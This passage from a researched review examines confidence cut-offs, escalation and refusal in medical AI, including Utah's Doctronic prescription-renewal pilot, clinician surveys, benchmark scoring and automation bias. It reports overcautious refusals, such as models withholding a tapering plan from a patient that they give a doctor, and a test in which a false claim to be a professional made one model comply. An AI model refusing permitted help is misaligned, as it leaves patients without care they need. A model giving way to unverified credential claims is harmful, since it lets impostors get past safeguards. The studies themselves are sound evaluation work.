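The questionnaire then described a mechanism that stops the agent and sends the case to a clinician when calibrated confidence falls below a cut-off. Asked how much this affected their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. This figure does not measure support for AI prescribing with the mechanism, because it probably includes many of the people who oppose AI prescribing under any conditions, for whom the question had no answer.

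Respondents also rated the safety of two agents relative to one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means equally safe. An agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents apparently consider an unreliable safeguard worse than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. But the questionnaire distinguished the agents only by the labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated", so the ratings measure what clinicians expect of calibration, not how such agents perform.

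Preferences for the display depended on the type of uncertainty, though less clearly than the researchers had predicted. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with a confidence for each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, but 36.9% wanted the options. Nearly a quarter (22.7%) said they would review both cases the same way.

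Respondents did not agree on who should set the cut-off. Organisation-level bodies, such as regulators, independent clinical boards and panels that include patients, together received 59.5% of the answers, and AI companies received 5.3%.

The last set of questions described a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent prescribed. In two versions, the agent neither reported its confidence nor escalated. In two others it did both, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Each pair had a low-confidence and a high-confidence version. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

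On average, they held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four versions. The gap was least clear when a clinician had approved a low-confidence prescription. This comparison probably understates the clinician's share, because it averages her rating with the patient's, which was always the lowest even though the patient had consented to the AI. According to one caption in the paper, organisations were not held more responsible than individuals when the agent escalated.

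When the agent escalated a case, respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible if the agent's confidence was low than if it was high. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly make a judgment under uncertainty. But the difference was only 0.16 points, and the survey did not test whether clinicians would still accept more responsibility in a busy clinic or with an unfamiliar patient.

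Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for US prescribers in general. The researchers suspect that the survey also attracted people with negative views. Even so, the sample would have to be very unusual for most US prescribers to support letting AI companies set the cut-off when only 5.3% of respondents did.

### Utah's renewal pilot

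Utah has allowed Doctronic to try automated prescription renewal on real patients. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the company's agent renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah waived the legal requirements that would normally prevent this, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). The original list of about 190 drugs ranged from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban.

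Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The software also escalates a case when it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication, or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no values for these thresholds.

Physician review shrinks in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
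- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

News reports describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The second difference matters because a sample would leave most renewals in that phase without any review.

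The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no score the agent must reach before the next phase. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the agent gets 2% wrong, reviewers can expect to find five errors, too few to estimate the error rate with much precision. The state has asked more of two newer pilots. August AI and the pelvic floor therapy service Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay.

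In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, the agent escalated about 9 needlessly and recommended renewal in 6 or 7 that the first physician was not ready to approve. In the second phase, renewals like those 6 or 7 would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

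The state also reports that in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first physician or a second one approved. This measure is generous because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, offers a better comparison by reporting that reviewers agree with the agent about as often as they agree with each other. It also reports that an independent evaluation has begun.

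In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce responded a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointing out that a physician still approved every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, focused its criticism on the later phases, in which human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

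In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every recommendation in the pilot before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. In its update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. Since physicians have approved every renewal, the lack of incidents is little evidence of how the agent would perform without them.

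The cut-off may be harder to oversee than the phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many escalations overly cautious. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes state officials' view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The agreement requires the state's written approval for amendments to Doctronic's proposal, but the proposal already provides for regular updates to "safety parameters". Because it contains no values for the thresholds, the company could arguably change them without an amendment. The state might then learn of the change only from a higher approval rate in a monthly report.

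### How much work to take from radiologists

The evidence for selective prediction is stronger in breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI software first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% less screen reading.

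The 44% reduction in readings depends mostly on how many mammograms the programme sends to a second radiologist, more than on the software. If 10% get two readings and the rest get one, radiologists make 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. If 30% get two readings, the reduction falls to 35%. It cannot exceed 50% unless radiologists leave some mammograms unread, as in the Mirai simulation.

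Ciurescu and colleagues support AI as a second reader and a sorting tool, not as a replacement for radiologists. They also found the gain in detection less certain across trials. Pooling MASAI with two other prospective trials gave an estimate of 13% more cancers detected, but the margin of error included no gain.

### When software abstains too often

A cautious cut-off may seem less safe to patients than to the developer, for whom an abstention never counts as a wrong answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's test of a program in 11 Thai clinics. The program examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

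Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, so the images were worse than those the developers had used. When the program rejected an image, the protocol called for the patient to see an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. This frustrated nurses, particularly when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph.

The researchers eventually changed the protocol so that specialists would review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The program's quality standard stayed the same, which was probably better than lowering it. A lower standard would have produced more answers, but some would have come from images too blurred to show early disease.

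The developers chose the image standard, but patients bore most of the burden when images failed to meet it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), a paper on unclear responsibility for clinical AI, includes the Thai programme as one of its four cases.

Doctronic's agent can also abstain without escalating to a physician. Under the agreement, if the agent cannot identify the patient or read the prescription label, it gives the patient a polite message and a technical support address. That may not be enough help for a patient with a worn label and two tablets left.

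### How clinicians perform on deferred cases

The calculation for the invented clinic used *h*, the share of escalated cases that clinicians get wrong. Measuring *h* before the software arrives is enough only if it stays the same afterwards. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), using a simulated exercise in which 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients.

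The clinicians' decisions were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians it was abstaining, they were right 64% of the time, so abstention prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

The kinds of mistakes changed, however. Clinicians who learned that the system had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. The accuracy estimates have margins of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and one experiment cannot establish how large the effect would be on a ward. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to measure *h* with the software running and to tell clinicians that an abstention is not a negative result.

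### The case for automating safe cases

The best argument for automating prescription renewals is that an agent could be more thorough than the current process and available at any hour. It could ask every patient about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. A patient who waits a week for a renewal may run out of tablets, and all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

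Automation can also improve the care of patients whose cases still go to a clinician. Suppose that in the invented clinic, under the cut-off of 0.95, clinicians get 4% of the 200 easier escalated requests wrong and 12% of the 200 hardest. Those 8 and 24 errors, plus the 12 automated ones, total 44. Lowering the cut-off to 0.90 automates the 200 easier requests, which raises the automated errors to 28 but gives clinicians twice as long for each of the hardest cases. If the extra time cuts their error rate on those cases from 12% to 8%, they make 16 errors, and the total is again 44. Any larger improvement would make the lower cut-off safer overall, and patients with simple requests would get their drugs sooner. Requiring human review of every request can therefore cause harm too, although the harm is spread across rushed decisions and long waits.

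The licensing board objects that a renewal is also a chance to reconsider treatment, and a count of wrong renewals does not measure what patients lose when nobody takes that chance. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician. But Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the agent does not alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal. The company sends the information to a national prescription database, which the doctor's records system may be able to consult, and otherwise leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor.

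The argument also depends on what managers do with the time that automation saves. If the invented clinic halves its reviewing staff along with its reviews, each clinician is as rushed as before and still gets 12% of the hardest cases wrong, so the total is 52 errors instead of 44.

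## Refusal in medical chatbots and language models

A language model may refuse a question that it would probably answer correctly, and changing a confidence cut-off will not fix that. Somebody has to find the source of the refusal, which may be a company or a filter that neither the clinician nor the patient knows about.

### Where refusal is set

Developers set a model's initial behaviour in training by rewarding some answers and penalising others. Gringras (2026) describes in *IatroBench* how this can produce needless refusals. If dangerous answers are penalised heavily and unhelpful ones hardly at all, refusing is the best-scoring response to any question that looks risky. Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued. In one survey of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised defensive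 medicine.

The organisation that deploys a model can add instructions, which the model receives at the start of every conversation. A pharmacy chain might tell its chatbot to leave all questions about prescription doses to the pharmacists. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always, so some designers enforce such rules with a separate filter.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a filter of this kind in a diagnostic aid for clinicians in poorly resourced settings. It checks the clinician's text before the model receives it and blocks several kinds of question, including any about doses for children. The designers give the example of the dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, for a 3 kg newborn. A small model will ordinarily produce a number, and a wrong one is the most harmful output they can imagine from the system. In a test on 21 questions, the filter blocked the 9 it should have and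 passed the 12 harmless ones. With so few harmless questions, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be above 20%. An advantage of the filter is that it works the same way after somebody retrains or replaces the model.

### Usage policies and verified clinicians

A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. In October 2025, OpenAI barred the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, including medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI told CTV News that the restriction was "not a new change to our terms", and the law firm Baker Donelson advised its clients that the tools would keep answering as before.

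OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, now apply the rule to people "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. On a plain reading, a patient may ask about her own medicine, but a company that sells a dosing chatbot must involve a licensed professional. Nobody may state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The policy also prohibits automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, although OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. A prescribing agent built on OpenAI's models might need an exception once physicians review only a sample of its renewals.

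According to Gringras, Anthropic says that helpfulness takes priority over harmlessness when withholding information would cause harm, and OpenAI has published similar statements. These statements do not specify which medical questions ChatGPT will decline.

OpenAI also runs a separate service for some licensed clinicians. The help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States as eligible. Applicants give their National Provider Identifier, a number that US health providers hold, and an outside company verifies their licence. Registered nurses and radiographers are not on the list, although hospitals can buy another version for their staff. OpenAI advertises features such as cited medical sources and help with documentation, but does not advertise fewer refusals. It states that clinicians "remain responsible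 for all care decisions".

Unless a chatbot's operator checks licences, it has only the user's word that they are a clinician. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), which tested models on risky questions about eating disorders, found that a false claim to be a professional made Qwen much more likely to comply, while Gemma still mostly refused. One model may therefore answer an impostor who claims to be a doctor, while another may refuse a real doctor.

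### One question from three people

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen. The chatbot can respond cautiously in five ways:

- *Refusing* means declining to give a figure.
- *Hedging* means giving a figure along with the reasons it may be wrong for some people.
- *Adding a disclaimer* means stating that the chatbot is not a medical professional.
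- *Asking for missing facts* means finding out, for instance, whether the person has liver disease.
- *Redirecting* means sending the person to a pharmacist, a doctor or an emergency department.

A chatbot can refuse a request and still give some help in the same reply. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) describes OpenAI's term "safe completion" as an initial refusal followed by a constructive or partial answer.

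The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, though some packets list a lower limit. Anyone can look this up, but a good reply still depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | What the chatbot's operator knows | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, about a frail patient who weighs 38 kg | A verified licence and the relevant facts | The usual limit, the guidance on reducing it for low weight or liver disease, and the source, with no advice to "ask a pharmacist" |
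| Patient with flu who also takes a cold remedy | Her own account of what she takes | The limit on the packet, a warning that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, and questions about her weight, liver and drinking |
| Unidentified user who gives no details | Nothing | The limit for a healthy adult, who should take less, a question about who the dose is for, and where to get urgent help if somebody has already taken too much |

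The unidentified user might be a parent with a sick toddler or a person considering an overdose. Refusing to give the dose printed on the packet would do little to protect either of them. Asking who the dose is for could reveal that it is for a toddler, for whom the adult dose would be dangerous. If the user then asks how much would cause serious harm, the chatbot should withhold that figure, ask whether the user is safe, and give a crisis line.

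The replies differ much more for gentamicin. Hospital staff usually give it by injection and adjust the dose to the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A pharmacist needs the dosing table, preferably from a published formulary rather than a model's memory. A parent does not need to calculate the dose but may well want to know how staff chose it and how they are monitoring the baby. The model can give an unidentified user the same explanation as the parent.

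### How often models refuse medical questions

Outright refusals are now rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per model in each language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, and Gemini-3-Flash never. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in two African languages, Zulu (2.0%) and Swahili (1.5%).

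These rates include only replies that declined explicitly and contained nothing of substance. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals in conversations about mental health, also counts replies that steer the conversation elsewhere. Under that broader definition, these rates would be higher.

Refusals are more common in some other settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave harmless instructions to 72 models acting as the controller of a robotic health attendant. The models refused 11.9% of the instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca reports that UpToDate Expert AI, a reference tool for clinicians, declined 19% of real clinical questions in a study in *Nature Medicine*. In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), he argues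 that many such refusals may be good medicine, because a question can omit a fact, such as kidney function, that is needed for a safe answer. The 19% figure does not distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a general audit of language models, found that a model with few needless refusals on one benchmark may have many on another. Alarming words alone can trigger a refusal, so *CLINIC* (2025) tests medical models with legitimate requests that contain them, such as one to define a lethal dose of morphine.

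### What patients get and doctors get

Gringras looked for useful information missing from otherwise polite replies, which is hard to count. He wrote 60 scenarios. In all but six, good clinical advice was likely to conflict with a model's safety training; the six were controls in which caution was correct. Forty-four of the scenarios formed 22 pairs, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. Six models produced 3,600 responses in the main run, and the scoring covered harm from both what a reply contained and what it left out.

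In one pair of questions, a patient has taken alprazolam (Xanax), a benzodiazepine sedative, for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, her GP won't prescribe the drug, and she has ten days of tablets left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she asks how to taper. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give her a tapering schedule but warned her about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist with such a patient, all five responses included a schedule.

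Across five models, replies to patients left out more than replies to doctors did, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. (Gringras excluded GPT-5.2 because many of its replies to doctors were blank.) Scores on a checklist of useful actions suggest that safety training contributed to the gap. For actions likely to conflict with that training, the models scored 68.9% with patients and 82.0% with doctors. For other actions, they scored almost the same, 71.2% and 72.9%. If the models had simply understood the doctors' questions better, they should have scored higher with doctors on both kinds of action.

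The size of the gap is much less certain, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash scored them instead, the average gap was 0.22 points. Claude's own gap dropped from 0.65 to 0.06, while Llama 4's rose from 0.38 to 0.83. Of the 551 responses that Claude marked as having a harmful omission, Gemini found none in 477. Two physicians who graded 100 responses agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, although Gringras faults the scoring rules all three used as too lenient on refusals. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail. The study therefore supports the claim that asking like a patient gets a less complete answer, but it is weak evidence about which model withholds most.

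### The disappearing disclaimer

Some models may still withhold too much, but the standard warning that a chatbot is not a doctor has almost disappeared. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models dating from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, putting each question to every model three times.

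| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For questions about medical images, the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% among 2023 models to 1.05% among 2025 models. Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Dropping disclaimers as accuracy improves is questionable, because patients have less reason to check answers that are usually right and so may miss the occasional serious error.

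The decline in disclaimers is real but easy to misread, because the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about three fifths of it comes from mental health questions. The model attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, so disclaimers were already rare on questions like the one about paracetamol.

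Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the chatbot's own limits as disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to see a doctor, so a reply could tell a patient to go straight to hospital and still be recorded as having no disclaimer. Researchers have to test directly whether chatbots send people to the right place.

### Tests of chatbot triage

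OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the US hospital group Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's researchers had just completed the first independent safety test of the service.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and tested ChatGPT Health on 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each case. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When a case clearly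 needed only care at home, 65% of responses recommended more care, usually a routine appointment.

The 52% figure, which attracted a lot of attention, comes from four cases of just two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers found no such errors in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

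The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six general models in several formats. On the four emergency cases, 17% of responses to the original prompt were not urgent enough. That share was 50% when the models answered a more natural message in their own words and 21% when they answered that message with a single letter.

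Every free-text answer counted as an "error" advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scorers had to record as 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient could check or report, such as a blood glucose reading, and 37% asked a question. A physician who reviewed 23 of the responses rated 20 as safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they cannot show that it is safe, but they do show that 52% is an unreliable estimate of how often such services give dangerous advice.

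The answer format is less likely to explain Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings on suicide. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none, although such results do not make suicide less likely. In a wider set of 14 suicide cases, the banner never appeared for 10. A chatbot can ask an asthma patient a follow-up question, but a person in crisis may not send a second message.

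Other 2026 tests suggest that triage errors vary by model and that a model's stated confidence does little to reveal them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, out of 50 responses per model to high-risk respiratory cases, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 gave advice that was not urgent enough. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that underestimated an emergency, all with high confidence ratings, so a rule to abstain at low confidence would not have prevented any of them.

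In these cases, the chatbot did a triage nurse's job without being able to examine the patient. There were almost no refusals, even where they might have helped. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which gave models misleading medical evidence, found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, some of them to potentially hazardous questions.

### What benchmarks reward

Developers train models partly to do well on benchmarks, so their scoring rules can influence how often a chatbot refuses. OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 48,562 criteria and covers recognising emergencies, seeking missing context and handling uncertainty, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Each criterion adds points for good content or deducts them for bad. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that HealthBench adds up the points without requiring any minimum coverage, so good content can make up for bad.

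HealthBench does not treat every refusal alike, because a reply that declines to give a dose can still earn points for asking the right question. But the incentive depends on the weights. Take an invented rubric for the paracetamol question:

- 7 points for the correct limit
- 3 points for asking about liver disease and other medicines
- minus 8 points for a dangerously high limit

A bare refusal scores 0, and a reply that only asks the question scores 3. A reply that gives a limit without asking scores 7 if the limit is right and −8 if it is dangerously high. If *q* is the chance of being right, answering beats refusing when

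7*q* > 8(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 53%. A developer who wanted the best score would train the model to answer even if nearly half its answers were dangerous. To beat asking first, the model would need to be right more than 73% of the time, which is still far too low for a dose.

Even this modest deterrent disappears if a benchmark raises each negative score to zero, because a dangerous guess then scores no lower than a refusal. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, averages all the grades first and limits only the final mean to the reporting range, so a dangerous answer can still lower the result. In PhysicianBench, by contrast, a model passes a case only if it meets every checkpoint, and asking a well-chosen question earns nothing on its own.

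Lesaca proposes that evaluators examine each refusal and ask whether information was missing, how dangerous a wrong answer could be, and whether the reply sent the person somewhere safe. This requires clinical judgment and takes more work than counting refusals, but a count does not distinguish refusing to repeat the instructions on a paracetamol packet from refusing to guess a newborn's gentamicin dose.

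### Is refusal paternalism?

A woman who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of paracetamol is making a decision about her own body, using information printed on the box. Refusing to answer is paternalistic because it restricts her choice for her own good. It also does little for her safety, since she may then turn to a source that doesn't ask whether she has liver problems. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests mental health answers against Australian professional ethics, found that models that refused more often tended to score lower on ethical quality, so refusal is not a reliable sign of good professional conduct.

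The objection that refusal is paternalistic is weaker when someone else bears the risk. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong gentamicin dose for her child, the child suffers the consequences. Refusing to calculate the dose for her is no more paternalistic than keeping the drug behind a pharmacy counter.

The alprazolam case is harder. The patient knows about the seizure risk, has tried the usual routes and asks a precise question. Yet in Gringras's own reference answer, a ten-day taper is an incomplete emergency measure, because ten days is too short for a safe full taper and she would need more tablets. No guideline validates the schedule he proposes. A chatbot could reasonably decline to present any ten-day schedule as safe. It would be much harder to justify not telling her that a safe taper takes longer than her supply will last, because without knowing this she may not realize that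 her most urgent need is a prescriber.

### Whom do disclaimers protect?

Many lawyers see warnings about professional advice mainly as protection for the company. Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift responsibility to users.

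The criticism is largely fair when the same disclaimer appears under every answer, whatever the risk. Such a disclaimer gives the paracetamol patient no reason to count the tablets in her cold remedy. It may still help someone who thinks a clinician has checked the reply. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question, but they measured only how often disclaimers appeared, not whether they changed what readers did.

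A more useful reply says what it is leaving out and why, names someone who can provide it, and explains what to do if that person is unavailable. For the alprazolam patient, it could explain that she needs a prescriber because her tablets will run out before she can finish a safe taper. It could also suggest asking a pharmacist today about an emergency supply and list the symptoms that mean she should go to an emergency department. A reader can check each part of this reply, and a clinician who sees it later can tell what the patient still needs.

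Claude's replies to her did much of this but still scored 2 out of 4 for harmful omission in its own evaluation. Her case was difficult partly because she had already tried her psychiatrist and her GP. A hospital that runs its own chatbot can do better by passing the conversation to an on-call pharmacist and making sure that somebody replies before the ten days are up.

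## What clinicians are shown and how it affects their judgment

When a hospital's chatbot passes a conversation to an on-call pharmacist, somebody has already chosen the display settings that determine what she will see. Her screen might show only the patient's messages, or it might add the chatbot's suggested answer, a confidence percentage, two alternatives or a link to a guideline. It might show the suggestion immediately or only after she has typed her own answer.

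A bare flag hides the patient's risk, but adding a recommendation, a percentage or an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

Suppose software marks a dense patch on a mammogram as suspicious. The woman's notes record an operation at that spot, and the patch has looked the same for six years, so it is almost certainly a scar. The radiologist has read the notes but calls her back for more tests anyway because of the mark. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it.

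Now suppose that nothing in the notes or the images shows whether the software is right, but the radiologist knows that when she and the software disagree about patches like this one, the software is right nine times out of ten. Following it is sensible, even though she will be wrong one time in ten, so accepting a wrong answer does not prove that she was biased. To distinguish bias from sensible reliance, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone and what evidence she had against the software's answer.

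### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, which Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

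| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The experiment probably exaggerates the total harm in practice, since few hospitals would keep software that was wrong 30% of the time.

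Language models can have a similar effect. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. That group scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's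 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Neither experiment included a group that worked without AI, so the gaps combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) separates the two effects better, because nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

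How often such errors reach patients depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, pathologists adopted a wrong prediction that made their diagnosis worse. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the model's errors. The overall rate would rise if the same pathologists used a less accurate model.

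*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

### Confidence displays and explanations

There is promising but limited evidence that showing clinicians an AI's confidence makes them accept fewer wrong recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested such a display with 72 physicians who had AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy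 rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The score also covers all of a physician's reasoning, not just how many wrong recommendations she accepted. Most importantly, the rating was the average of three other language models' assessments, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so it is more like a second opinion. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might also make.

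A confidence display can also make clinicians accept more AI recommendations, whether or not they are correct. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, a scoring system for AI recommendations cut the share that clinicians overrode from 88% to 33%. Clinicians overrode 1.7% of the recommendations with a displayed confidence of 90–99%. The drop in overrides is an improvement only if the recommendations that clinicians stopped overriding were correct.

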